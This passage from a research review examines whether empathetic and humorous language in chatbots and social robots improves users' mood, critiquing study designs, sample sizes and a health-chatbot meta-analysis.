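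The fall in negative affect is hard to interpret. Participants first rated how they would feel in an invented situation, and by the end of the chat, many may simply have stopped imagining that they'd had a bad day.

### How many participants such an experiment needs

Brun and colleagues' result may seem to contradict the Rose experiment, but their groups were far too small for that. A standard formula gives the number of people that an experiment needs in each group to detect an effect of size d:

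n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a d of 0.37, this gives 15.68 ÷ 0.137, or about 115 people per group.

Brun and colleagues had groups of 14 and 16 people. With groups that small, a comparison of final moods would detect a d of 0.37 only about one time in six. Even if the groups had ended with identical averages, the confidence interval would have run from roughly −0.7 to 0.7, which includes anything from a fairly serious harm to a benefit nearly twice as large as Rose's. Measuring mood beforehand helps because researchers can then adjust for initial differences. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.7, about 59 people per group are enough, still roughly four times as many as this experiment had.

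De Gennaro and colleagues had 64 people per group, enough to detect a d of 0.5. If the true effect is 0.37, an exact repeat would reach significance only slightly more than half the time. With groups that size, a result is significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.35, so experiments like this tend to exaggerate the small effects they find. The effect would probably be smaller if both groups used a chatbot. If it were 0.2, researchers would need 392 people per group to detect it.

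### Better-controlled comparisons

Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *It seemed like an annoying woman*, isolated the effect of wording more cleanly than the Rose experiment did. They recruited 127 people online to imagine being students and ask a chatbot about exam registration. All participants pursued the same goals in the same order, and the chatbot gave them the same facts from prewritten templates in one of three styles. For example, when a student had missed the deadline, the empathetic chatbot began "I'm really sorry", the matter-of-fact one scolded the student for not paying attention to deadlines, and the impersonal one just stated the rule.

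After the chat, participants rated how strongly they had felt six pleasant and six unpleasant feelings during it. Subtracting the unpleasant total from the pleasant total gives a score between −24 and 24. People who had the empathetic version scored 6.1 points higher than those who had the impersonal one. This is a d of about 0.6, estimated from the published p-value and assuming groups of equal size. The p-value was 0.014, above the stricter threshold of 0.008 that Vanderlyn and colleagues had set because they were testing several outcomes. They measured feelings only after the chat, so the groups' moods may have differed beforehand.

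This is some of the best evidence that empathetic wording alone can make a conversation feel more pleasant. The effect was probably larger because the impersonal version avoided personal pronouns and sounded stiff and official. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a longer trial that also used a cold comparison, with instructions for the neutral voice that specified "a professional and distant interaction". When people respond better to an empathetic agent than to a cold one, the empathy may have helped or the coldness may have hurt. Researchers would need a third version with ordinary good manners to separate the two effects.

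Another way to get more from a small sample is a crossover design, in which each person tries both versions and so serves as their own comparison. *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022) reports a crossover study of ten residents of an American senior community, with an average age of 77. In autumn 2018, each resident had six scripted 15-minute conversations with Ryan, a robot with an animated face. In three of them, Ryan responded to the resident's emotions, for example by returning smiles and saying "I'm sorry to hear that!" after an unhappy answer. In the other three, it ignored emotions and kept a blank face. Half the residents met the empathetic version first.

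Residents rated their mood before and after each session by choosing from a row of faces numbered 0 to 10. The median rose from 7 to 9, but Abdollahi and colleagues report this improvement for the two versions together, so it doesn't show whether one worked better than the other. An extra benefit from empathy would also have been hard to detect because 9 is close to the top of the scale.

People talked slightly more with the empathetic Ryan, giving 4.1 words per answer compared with 3.7. This doesn't show that they felt better, and the empathetic language may not have caused the difference, because the robot's face changed too. One resident liked Ryan when it smiled and found it "kind of crummy" when it didn't.

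### Sharing a feeling can spread it

According to the emotional contagion hypothesis, an agent that joins in a user's sadness will deepen it. *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes in education* offers some support for this. In this experiment on teaching about sustainable development, some people chatted with an AI instructed to be "Empathic" and others with one instructed to be "Compassionate". Psychologists often use "empathic" for suffering along with someone and "compassionate" for feeling concern and wanting to help.

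Distress averaged 1.90 after the empathic AI, 1.40 after the compassionate AI and 1.52 in the control condition. If the groups were of similar size, the empathic AI produced more distress than both the compassionate AI (d of about 0.75) and the control (d of about 0.57). The researchers added the comparison with the control afterwards, so it deserves less weight.

A lesson about the world's problems is different from a conversation about the user's own, and some distress may even be useful in teaching. Still, the result is a reason for designers not to treat all caring language as interchangeable. "I'm sorry you're going through this" expresses concern, while "this is heartbreaking, I can hardly bear it" presents the agent as distressed too. An experiment that mixed the two kinds could find no average effect even if each had a real one.

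### Empathy that users don't notice

Users can also fail to notice empathetic phrases. Trzebiński and colleagues tested VaccinChat, a chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines, on 196 unvaccinated Belgian adults in the spring of 2021. One version added phrases such as "Good question!" or "I understand your concern" to many of its answers, along with reminders that the choice was the user's own. The other version gave the same answers without these additions.

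The participants then rated statements such as "I felt understood during the conversation with the chatbot". The average was 2.94 out of 5 with the phrases and 3.05 without. Willingness to use or recommend the chatbot averaged 3.15 with the phrases and 3.45 without. Both averages were lower with the phrases, but neither difference was significant. With about 100 people per group, the experiment could probably have detected an effect of d = 0.4, so this null result is much more informative than Brun and colleagues'. However, Trzebiński and colleagues didn't measure mood, so their result is about how participants perceived the chatbot.

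The quality of the answers may have mattered more than the empathetic phrases. VaccinChat answered correctly only 53 per cent of the time on average. When it often replied that it did not understand a question, the phrases made people feel less supported, perhaps because "I understand your concern" sounds hollow next to "I don't understand". But only 44 people received any such reply, so this finding rests on a small part of the sample.

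Similarly, in a 2025 study by Darwesh and colleagues, an empathetic tone neither increased people's offers to help the fictional Katie Banks nor made the agent seem more empathetic. The two sets of instructions for GPT-4o differed by only a few sentences. Participants also complained that the conversations kept returning to the same points, and this annoyance may have kept them from noticing the caring tone.

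*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a longer trial of an exercise-coaching chatbot in which some users rated the least empathetic of three versions as the most empathetic, although a language model's scores of the conversations differed clearly between versions. The paper argues that people benefited from empathy they could not identify. If so, users' ratings of empathy are a poor check on whether an agent's wording could have affected them. But the argument depends on a link between the language model's scores and what users reported, and that link may exist because people in a better mood draw warmer replies from the chatbot.

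### Larger experiments with newer models

Several larger experiments have tested conversations with models much more capable than GPT-3.5. Most compare talking to an AI with doing something else, so they can show whether the conversation helped but not whether empathetic wording was the reason.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-4 chatbot with journaling. In the chatbot group, 334 people had three conversations of about five minutes on topics such as gratitude, guilt or a time they had felt depressed. Another 193 people wrote about the same kinds of topics for about a minute each. After every conversation or journal entry, they rated their current happiness from 0 to 100. The chatbot group reported being happier on nine of twelve topics, and the advantage was largest on the unhappiest topics.

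GPT-4 also scored the tone of every message. The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90 per cent of cases. It partly matched the user's tone but stayed more cheerful, and on unhappy topics the user's messages gradually became more positive too. On happy topics, the user's tone slipped slightly. Heffner and colleagues summarised the effect on happiness with a simple model:

happiness ~ sum of [weight × (tone of the user's message − expected tone)]

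The expected tone is neutral for the first message and matches the tone of the user's own first message for later ones. The first and last messages had the clearest influence on happiness. Heffner and colleagues interpret this as an effect of surprise, as when a result turns out better than someone expected. But a user's opening tone is a very rough measure of what they expect, and the model would fit just as well if people who cheered up for any reason wrote more cheerfully.

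Heffner and colleagues recruited the chatbot and journaling groups separately, and the chatbot group was older (45 on average, against 37) and had a smaller share of women (43 per cent, against 62). The chatbot's advantage remained after they adjusted for age, gender, education and depression, but adjustment can't replace random assignment. They also excluded 48 of the 382 people who started in the chatbot group, some of whom had not finished their conversations, but only seven of the 200 journal writers. If unhappy people were more likely to give up on the chatbot, the exclusions would overstate its advantage.

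Journal writers rated their happiness about a minute after recalling something painful, while chatbot users had several more minutes to recover. This difference in timing could produce the pattern in the data, where the chatbot's advantage was largest on the saddest topics. A chatbot that asked plain questions for five minutes would have been a more useful control.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) comes closer to that design, though it measured loneliness instead of mood. It compared a caring AI companion with a plain AI assistant and a control condition, with more than 900 people in the companion and assistant groups combined. The companion reduced loneliness more than the assistant did. Average scores for feeling heard were 71 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the control.

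This is fairly strong evidence that a caring chatbot can relieve loneliness better than a businesslike one. But the assistant seems to have been worse at holding a conversation. People's views of how well the chatbot performed explained part of the companion's advantage, although feeling heard explained more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the same line of research and adds that companions did better than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as well as talking to a human stranger.

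*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and larger still, with 1,951 people across three experiments, but it doesn't show whether empathetic language improves mood. In two of the experiments, participants spent five minutes telling either an AI or another person about a recent emotional experience. The AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) and the human listeners got the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. Participants rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had asked for an AI. They also rated the empathy they had experienced, their enjoyment and their satisfaction, but the main outcomes didn't include how they felt afterwards. The experiments could easily have included a mood scale before and after the conversation, and a second version of the AI with plain wording.

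### Other reasons a user might feel better

When mood does improve, empathy is only one of several possible causes. De Gennaro and colleagues themselves suggest novelty, since talking to an animated character was more fun in 2020 than filling in a form. Heffner and colleagues checked for novelty by comparing journal entries with people's opening messages to the chatbot, written before it had replied. The messages and entries were almost the same length (13 and 12 words) and similar in tone. This makes it less likely that chatbot users started out more excited, but they may still have enjoyed the novelty of getting answers.

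Novelty also doesn't guarantee a better mood. In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*, talking to a robot run by a language model did not significantly change students' pleasure or arousal in any of four sessions, even the first.

Venting is a more serious alternative explanation. *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* found that people felt less upset about an event immediately after writing about it than about an event they had not written about, even though no one replied to them. The difference had disappeared a week later. De Gennaro and colleagues tried to rule out venting by asking both groups the same questions, but choosing answers such as "slightly excluded" from a menu gave participants little opportunity to vent.

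In *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), Hu and colleagues had young adults both write in a diary and talk to a chatbot. Negative affect fell further with the chatbot when people were moderately or highly aroused. This comparison is sounder than Heffner and colleagues' because the same people did both, in different orders. It suggests that getting a reply helps more than venting alone, but the reply could have helped by being kind, offering a way to cope or changing the subject.

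Distracting people from a bad feeling can improve their mood for a short time. *Functional near‐infrared spectroscopy approach to the emotional regulation effect of drawing* compared people who expressed their fear by drawing with people who drew as a distraction. The distracted group felt better than the other group immediately afterwards, but the difference disappeared after a brief rest. Most experiments with empathetic agents measure mood as soon as the conversation ends, when distraction would have its greatest effect. A second rating ten minutes later would be an easy way to check whether the improvement lasts.

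In customer service, the obvious explanation for an improved mood is that the chatbot solved the user's problem. In Brun and colleagues' experiment, both chatbots were about equally good at this, and negative affect fell about equally with both. A customer annoyed that Word keeps crashing may mostly want it fixed. If so, empathy could help more when there is nothing to fix, such as after a rejection or a loss.

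Even then, the comfort may come from seeing the event in a new way, which psychologists call reappraisal. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel and Schimpf (2026) tested overit, a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup in a single session. They randomly assigned 254 adults to either a survey followed by the chat or the survey alone. A week later, distress had fallen more in the chatbot group (d = 0.70). This effect was nearly twice that of Rose, and it was measured after a week rather than a few minutes.

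The control group had no conversation at all, so this result can't be attributed to reappraisal alone, and users may well have found overit kind too. Rose also offered a new interpretation by telling people that the others had probably been distracted. To separate the effects of sympathy and reinterpretation, an experiment would need four versions of the same chatbot: one with only sympathy, one with only a new interpretation, one with both and one with neither.

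## Humorous language: what makes it work and what makes it backfire

The breakup chatbot overit tried to comfort people by helping them see an event in a new way. A joke also makes people see something in a new way, though usually something less important and only for a moment.

### Why a joke is funny

Semantic script theory, which Kim and Chilton (2025) summarise in *AI Humor Generation*, holds that the opening of a joke leads listeners to one interpretation and the punchline makes them switch to another that also fits the facts. For example, a visitor asked Olivia, a robot receptionist in Singapore, whether the canteen had chicken feet, a Chinese delicacy. Olivia replied that it couldn't tell because the staff had their shoes on. The visitor was asking about the menu, but the reply treats the question as one about the staff's feet.

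The benign violation theory holds that a joke must break an expectation in a way that seems harmless. Suggesting that the canteen staff have chicken feet, for example, is rude but too silly to hurt anyone. Under this theory, a joke that breaks no expectation is dull, and one that seems threatening or wrong is offensive. Whether a joke seems harmless depends on the listener as well as the words. The joking NAO robot in *Existential Crisis* called one participant a potato, and the participant reacted badly, which the paper attributes to cultural differences.

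### Friendly, self-mocking and aggressive humour

Psychologists often sort humour into four styles, following a 2003 questionnaire by Martin and colleagues. One is self-enhancing humour, which means finding the funny side of a problem to keep one's own spirits up. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, leave it out of their model of chatbot personality because a chatbot doesn't need to cheer itself up. The other three styles apply more easily to agents.

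| Style | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly (affiliative) | Jokes to amuse the user and ease tension | "What's a rock's worst enemy? Paper, haha!" |
| Self-mocking (self-defeating) | Makes itself the target of the joke | "My puns are terrible, haha!" |
| Aggressive | Teases or uses sarcasm with little regard for the user's reaction | Calling the user a potato |

The rock joke comes from a chatbot that Ceha (2021) tested in *Affective Expressions in Conversational Agents for Learning Environments*, and the remark about puns from a voice assistant in Jonas and Taddicken's *Empathic, humorous, and... trustworthy?* (2025).

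People who use friendly humour tend to be in a more positive mood, and those who use self-mocking humour tend to be in a less positive one. These correlations are about the mood of the person joking, so they don't predict how a listener will feel.

### Timing, topic and the user's state

Dregger and colleagues distinguish humour style from humour competence, which includes judging whether a joke is appropriate. A designer can set the style in a few lines of instructions, but competence is harder to add because it depends on the situation.

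Whether a joke works depends partly on its timing. Niculescu, van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *Making Social Robots More Attractive*, chose Olivia's jokes in advance from a humour website and built the conversation around them so that each would come at a suitable moment. Language models can instead joke about whatever the user has just said, but they can still get the timing wrong, as happened with NAO's late replies and Sanbot's forced jokes.

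The topic matters too. Niculescu and colleagues ruled out sarcasm, dark humour, ethnic and sexist jokes, and intellectual jokes that some visitors might not understand. They also avoided self-mockery, partly because research suggested that Chinese listeners find little humour in misfortune. The light, inoffensive jokes that remained are a sensible choice for a receptionist who meets strangers all day, but even these can seem out of place when the subject is serious.

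The user's state is probably the hardest thing to judge. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models misjudged when humour was appropriate in emotionally sensitive conversations. Such mistakes are likely to do more harm with humour than with empathy, because a joke can hurt someone who is upset, while sympathy for someone who is fine is merely unnecessary.

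### Experiments that measured how users felt

In the late 1990s, Morkes, Kernal and Nass tested whether jokes help or distract people working on a task with a computer. Later summaries of the results conflict. According to Niculescu and colleagues, people who got jokes from a computer smiled and laughed more and found it more likeable and competent. According to Ceha, jokes had such benefits only when people believed they were chatting with another person. When they knew it was a computer, jokes made them smile and laugh less, and they spent less time on the task.

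This may be because the second summary mixes up two comparisons. People might laugh less with a computer than with a partner they believe is human, but still laugh more with a joking computer than with a serious one. Either way, smiles and laughter are only indirect evidence of how people felt.

Niculescu and colleagues asked users about their feelings. 28 people in Singapore asked a robot receptionist about a building's garden, swimming pool and canteen. Each person did this twice, with what seemed to be two different robots. As Olivia, the robot had a high-pitched voice and told two jokes. As Cynthia, it had a low-pitched voice, wore pigtails and told no jokes. A hidden operator played the robot's prepared answers.

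The jokes amused people, and 81 per cent visibly smiled or laughed. People also found the joking robot more entertaining, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 compared with 5 without the jokes. But the effect on their feelings was less clear. On seven scales, such as tense to relaxed, the overall median was 4.85 with the jokes and 4.29 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Only one of the seven scales differed significantly, with people feeling more comfortable with the joking robot. Testing seven scales separately gives up to a 30 per cent chance that at least one will differ significantly by luck.

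Olivia's voice could also explain the difference. In another part of the experiment, the same people arranged appointments with both characters, and neither told jokes. Olivia still scored higher on users' feelings (4.57, compared with 3.87 for Cynthia). Her lead was 0.70 points without jokes and 0.56 with them. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the jokes improved users' moods beyond any effect of the voice.

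The people did take the robot's food recommendation seriously. More than half of them came back to complain that stall no. 4 didn't sell the chicken feet the robot had recommended.

Ceha's experiment separated humour from other differences more cleanly. Participants had 40 minutes to teach rock classification to Sigma, a text chatbot playing a pupil. At the end of each exchange, Sigma had an 80 per cent chance of adding a remark. In one group, the remark was usually a friendly joke about rocks, and in another it was a self-mocking joke about Sigma's learning. The control group got plain comments such as "This topic is quite interesting!" All three versions sometimes wrote "haha", so the groups differed in humour but not in how chatty or cheerful Sigma was meant to be.

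Afterwards, participants answered questions about tension and enjoyment, and picked a cartoon figure that matched their mood. Neither tension nor enjoyment differed significantly between the groups. People who taught the self-mocking Sigma chose the neutral figure more often than the others did. But the analysis covered only 53 people, 17 or 18 per group. By the formula in the previous section, groups of 18 can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.93 or larger, so Ceha's study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

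The jokes may also have been too weak to help. Participants thought both joking versions had more of a sense of humour than the plain one, but didn't rate them as significantly funnier. Six of the 18 people in the friendly group also suggested that Sigma make fewer jokes, and some complained that the jokes were "distracting" or "tiresome".

The self-mocking jokes caused a different problem. People in that group were less likely to say they had enjoyed teaching Sigma. One participant said its remarks "made me feel like I wasn't doing a good job." Benign violation theory may explain this, because a pupil's joke about learning nothing also reflects badly on the teacher. But another participant said the jokes made Sigma seem more like a relative or peer than a robot.

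*Existential Crisis* reports the largest effect on users' feelings, but its comparison is much weaker. Twelve students on a social robotics course answered a NAO robot's questions about their health twice. One version of the robot made a witty remark after each answer, and the other just asked the next question. The students rated their feelings on ten of the PANAS words, seven positive and three negative. The positive words averaged 3.3 out of 5 with the joking robot and 2.2 with the plain one. The biggest differences were for "excited" and "enthusiastic", which both averaged 4.0 with the joking robot and 2.25 with the plain one. The negative words also averaged slightly higher with the joking robot, at 1.7 compared with 1.4.

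A designer would expect this pattern if humour makes people more excited as well as happier. But the plain robot was deliberately formal and never responded to anything the students said. Students said talking to it was like filling in a form. A robot that said "Good for you" after each answer might have produced much of the same improvement. The students also seem to have filled in both sets of ratings after meeting both robots, so they were comparing memories rather than reporting how they felt at the time. With only 12 students, the researchers ran no significance tests.

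Few other trials appear to have tested whether a humorous agent improves mood or reduces stress. Ceha cites a preliminary study in which a virtual tutor's jokes and funny pictures seemed to ease learners' emotions. Quan and colleagues cite a ten-day trial in which a chatbot with friendly humour helped younger adults exercise more by keeping them engaged. That result is useful for a health app, but it doesn't show that the participants' mood improved.

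### Experiments that measured only what users thought

Several recent experiments use newer models or larger samples, but they asked people about the agent or its messages instead of their own mood.

Dregger and colleagues compared friendly, self-mocking and aggressive humour in a German chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and recommended films. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions. Three had instructions to use one of the humour styles each, a fourth had instructions to be serious, and the control had no personality instructions. The final sample was 172 people, with 31 to 39 in each group.

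Aggressive humour backfired. Satisfaction averaged 2.77 with the aggressive version and 3.68 with the control, a large effect (d of about 1.1). People also had a weaker sense of dealing with a social being when the chatbot was aggressive than when it was friendly.

Friendly humour didn't increase satisfaction either, with an average of 3.51, slightly below the control. Calculated from the published figures, the effect was about −0.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.3, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible. Enjoyment of the conversation, the experiment's closest measure of feeling, did not differ significantly between the five versions.

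The comparison between styles is not quite fair, though, because the aggressive humour was much more noticeable. Users rated the aggressive version 4.0 for aggressive humour, but the friendly version only 3.0 for friendly humour. The self-mocking version scored 3.5 for friendly humour, so users seem to have taken its jokes about itself as friendly. Users reacted quite differently to Sigma, but a film chatbot that makes fun of itself doesn't suggest that the user has done anything wrong.

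The experiment also excluded 45 of its 217 participants for sending too few messages or finishing too quickly. These would include anyone who gave up early because the jokes were annoying. The aggressive group was still the largest after these exclusions, so there is no obvious sign that its users left in large numbers.

Jonas and Taddicken examined what happens at the moment of a joke. They scripted a nine-and-a-half-minute conversation in which a voice assistant answered someone's questions about nutritional supplements. The assistant made four empathetic remarks and four jokes, two friendly and two self-mocking. In one joke, it asked what a magnesium capsule's favourite sport was and answered "Dosage high-jump, haha!" People in Germany watched a video of the conversation while rating trustworthiness on a slider from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very).

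In a laboratory, 36 people rated the trustworthiness of an assistant in a video, and their ratings averaged 66 over the whole video. Ratings fell to between 33 and 39 after each of the four jokes, then recovered quickly. Only the first of the four empathetic remarks was followed by a notable drop, to 51, but empathetic remarks didn't raise trustworthiness above the level of plain factual statements. Ratings were highest when the assistant named its sources, explained distinctions or warned about the risks of supplements.

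A second study with 503 people online found a similar but weaker pattern. The last joke no longer caused a notable drop, and neither did any empathetic remark. Jonas and Taddicken then sorted these people into four groups by how their ratings changed during the video:

- Some 30 per cent were sceptical. Their average was 56, and it fell to between 44 and 47 after every joke.
- The largest group, 44 per cent, had an average of 74 and dropped to about 61 after three of the jokes.
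- Another 18 per cent trusted the assistant throughout, with an average of 85 and no notable drop after any joke.
- The remaining 7 per cent distrusted it throughout, with an average of 24 and dips after two of the jokes.

The trusting group also found the assistant the funniest. Perhaps people forgive jokes that amuse them, but people who already like AI may judge its humour and reliability more generously.

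Interviews with 15 of the laboratory participants help explain the drops. Many saw the jokes as an imitation of human behaviour, and some thought them unprofessional for a source of health information. One said of the humour, "It's supposed to make me trust the device more," but found it did the opposite. Another said the information had seemed trustworthy but the laughs just didn't fit. For people like this, the slider ratings may have reflected irritation more than doubt. A joke about a capsule's favourite sport also contains no information to trust, so a brief drop in the ratings doesn't necessarily mean people doubted the facts about magnesium.

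No group watched the video without the jokes, so the studies can't show whether humour lowered trust in the assistant overall. The participants were also watching someone else's conversation, and nobody measured their mood. The jokes did nothing to explain the subject, and one interviewee suggested that humour could help if it illustrated the explanation. The synthetic voice, which was edited to sound more robotic and said "haha" out loud, probably also made the humour less effective.

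Quan and colleagues found no such backlash when they added humour to written health stories. They had 31 people aged 61 to 82 read four short stories by GPT-4o-mini, each told by a fictional person trying to build a healthier habit. Two were humorous, with a gently self-mocking narrator, and two were plain. A separate panel of 12 people rated the humorous versions about two points funnier on a ten-point scale.

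The humour made no significant difference to any of five ratings, including how much readers empathised with the narrator and how authentic the story felt. All five estimates were slightly lower with humour, by 0.10 to 0.19 points out of 7. More than half of all ratings were at the maximum, which left little room for humour to improve them. Some readers enjoyed the jokes, but one who said they liked humour complained that some stories were "trying to be funny and clever". Another enjoyed the humour in the first story but then grew tired of the style, much like the people who wanted fewer jokes from Sigma. The readers were judging stories rather than having a conversation, so the results are only indirectly relevant to chatbots.

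### Can language models write good jokes?

Weak jokes could explain some of these disappointing results. Kim and Chilton show that models can be funnier with more help. Their system, HumorSkills, writes captions for photographs in the style of popular Instagram comments. GPT-4o first describes the picture in detail and looks for funny angles, including comparisons with familiar problems such as a bad group project. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on funny Instagram comments then writes 30 captions, and another model picks the best five.

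In one example, a huge excavator demolishes a building while a person sprays the rubble with a hose. One caption compares this person to a member of a group project who contributes almost nothing. This caption follows script theory closely, because the reader first sees a building site and then has to see it as a student presentation.

Fans of this kind of humour rated captions for 20 photographs. HumorSkills' captions were significantly funnier than those GPT-4o wrote with ordinary instructions. They scored 0.08 points lower on a five-point scale than the most popular comments people had written for the same pictures. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), which doesn't prove that the two were equally funny, but a gap this small hardly matters. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well be funnier.

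However, the fans rated the captions, not their own mood. People can find a joke funny without feeling noticeably better afterwards, as many of Olivia's visitors may have done. They may also react differently if they know a machine wrote the joke.

Conversation is a harder setting as well. HumorSkills could write 30 captions and discard 25 of them, but an agent that took that long to reply might leave an awkward silence. HumorSkills also wrote for a known audience that had come to look at jokes. A chatbot user may have come for help with a bill or a diagnosis and, unlike the person with the hose, may have to read a joke about their own situation.

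## How large the effect is when studies are combined

Many of the experiments described so far had only a few dozen participants, too few to detect a modest change in mood. A meta-analysis can help by averaging the effect sizes from many experiments.

### How a meta-analysis works

The researcher first converts each result to a common scale, such as g, and then takes a weighted average:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

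weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty in one experiment's result, which shrinks with more participants, and τ² is how much the true effect varies between experiments. A model that includes τ², called a random-effects model, suits this subject because sympathy from a vaccination chatbot may well have a different effect from sympathy after a breakup.

Suppose an experiment with 50 people per group finds an effect of 0.8, and another with 500 per group finds 0.2. Their values of v are about 0.04 and 0.004. If τ² is zero, the large experiment gets ten times the weight of the small one, and the average is 0.25. If τ² is 0.05, the large experiment gets less than twice the weight, and the average rises to 0.43. So when true effects vary, small experiments count for much more. This is a problem if small experiments tend to be published only when they find an effect.

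Averaging results across experiments reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a flaw that most of the experiments share. For example, if most of them compared a warm chatbot with an unusually cold one, the pooled effect will exaggerate the benefit of warmth.

### The pooled effect for health chatbots

The most relevant meta-analysis is *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It includes 31 experiments that varied a health chatbot's social skills, such as empathy, humour, small talk or referring back to what the user had said, and pools 25 of them, with 4,525 participants in total. The control groups used a chatbot with less of the skill or none of it, which is a much better comparison than a waiting list or a questionnaire.

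| Outcome | Pooled effect (g) | 95 per cent confidence interval | Effect sizes | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 105 | 20 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 | 33 | 11 |
| Psychological outcomes | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 26 | 11 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 | 21 | 3 |

Qin and colleagues state that three experiments measured health outcomes. The other numbers in the last column follow from their tests for publication bias, which used one effect size per experiment. The figure of 0.49 therefore seems to come from 11 experiments, not from all 25 experiments or all 4,525 people.

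The chatbots with more social skill clearly got better ratings, and their users had better psychological outcomes. The effects on use and health could easily be zero. The health estimate also depends heavily on individual experiments. Removing one raises it to 0.44, and removing another lowers it to 0.00.

### What an effect of 0.49 means

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a random user of the more skilled chatbot scores better than a random user of the control version is:

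probability = Φ(g ÷ √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The √2 appears because the difference between two randomly chosen people's scores varies more than a single person's score does. A g of 0.49 gives 64 per cent, and the ends of its confidence interval give 55 and 71 per cent.

An average effect of this size doesn't mean that the chatbot helped 64 per cent of its users, because the same average could come from a small benefit for everyone or a large benefit for a few. In the Rose experiment, where mood scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.49 would be a difference of about 0.4 points. That is noticeable in an average but small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

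### How much the results vary

The confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.78 describes uncertainty about the average effect. Results from individual experiments can fall well outside it, and these varied a lot. A statistic called Q measures how far the results scatter around their average. If chance alone caused the scatter, Q for the psychological outcomes would be about 25, but it was 240. By the usual formula, chance does not explain roughly 90 per cent of the variation between results.

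Qin and colleagues report that the effect was stable across health topics, but their estimates don't look stable. The effect on psychological outcomes was 0.60 for mental health chatbots, 0.15 for those giving medical information and 0.01 for those promoting healthy behaviour. These differences were not statistically significant, but with so few experiments, even a large difference might not be. Warmth might plausibly matter more to people who want to talk about their feelings than to people who want practical information.

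Year of publication did make a significant difference. The effect on psychological outcomes fell by 0.26 per year (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.44). Qin and colleagues call this a slight decrease, but 0.26 is more than half of the pooled effect. At that rate, an effect of 0.49 in the middle of the period would fall to about zero two years later.

They suggest that the novelty wore off, or that users came to expect more than the chatbots could deliver. The control chatbots may also have improved, leaving less room for added warmth to help. However, the experiments span only a few years, and the earlier ones may have differed in other ways, so the trend is not a reliable basis for predicting how people will respond to the language models of 2026.

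### Weak experiments and missing ones

Two of the reviewers rated each experiment for risk of bias, the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. They considered how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether everyone got the intended treatment, how much data was missing, how the researchers measured outcomes, and whether they might have reported only the results they preferred. Of the 25 experiments, one had a low risk of bias, 13 raised some concerns and 11 had a high risk. Pooling the experiments makes the average more precise but doesn't correct any bias in the individual results.

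Publication bias can make the average of the published results too high, even if every experiment is sound, because experiments that find a clear effect are more likely to be published. The bias is greatest among small experiments, since only large effects reach significance in them.

Researchers look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each experiment's effect against its precision. Without this bias, small experiments should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the average. If small experiments with weak or negative effects are missing, the plot looks lopsided. Egger's test checks whether the plot is more lopsided than chance would explain.

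The test found no sign of publication bias in ratings of the chatbot (p = 0.73), but the result for psychological outcomes (p = 0.06) was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Qin and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of publication bias, which is too reassuring. A test on 11 experiments can easily miss such bias, and because they picked one effect size at random from each experiment, a different draw might have put the p-value for psychological outcomes below 0.05.

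There are other signs that the average is fragile. Among journal articles alone, the effect was 0.32, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.73, which includes zero, so those articles don't establish that there is any effect. Conference papers averaged about 1.06, though the difference between publication types was not significant. No single experiment is responsible for the whole effect, since leaving out one at a time gave averages between 0.37 and 0.54.

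### What the experiments changed and measured

The "psychological outcomes" differed between experiments. Some experiments measured positive and negative emotion or a reduction in stress. Others measured whether people felt supported, or felt that the chatbot had understood and accepted their emotions. Feeling supported is close to a judgement of the chatbot, which may help explain why the effects on ratings and on psychological outcomes were almost the same size.

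Qin and colleagues cite only two experiments on positive and negative emotion. One tested EMMA, a wellbeing chatbot that acknowledged users' moods and added emotional wording and emojis. In the other, from a 2018 dissertation, a person secretly operated the chatbot and validated people's feelings in its replies. The pooled figure is therefore only indirect evidence about mood.

The chatbots' social skills varied just as much. Of the 31 experiments in the wider review, 18 used empathetic replies, six had the chatbot talk about its own supposed experiences, and four had it explain its advice. One symptom checker, for example, named the two symptoms that pointed most strongly to its diagnosis. Such an explanation may reassure people, but it isn't empathetic or humorous language.

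Only three experiments used humour, and two of those combined it with other skills. A COVID-19 chatbot sent funny animated images but also used emojis and empathetic phrases. Another chatbot, from 2008, ended its sessions with jokes and made fun of itself, but it also made small talk and remembered earlier conversations. This was too little evidence for Qin and colleagues to estimate the effect of humour separately, so the average effect of 0.49 does not show whether adding jokes helps.

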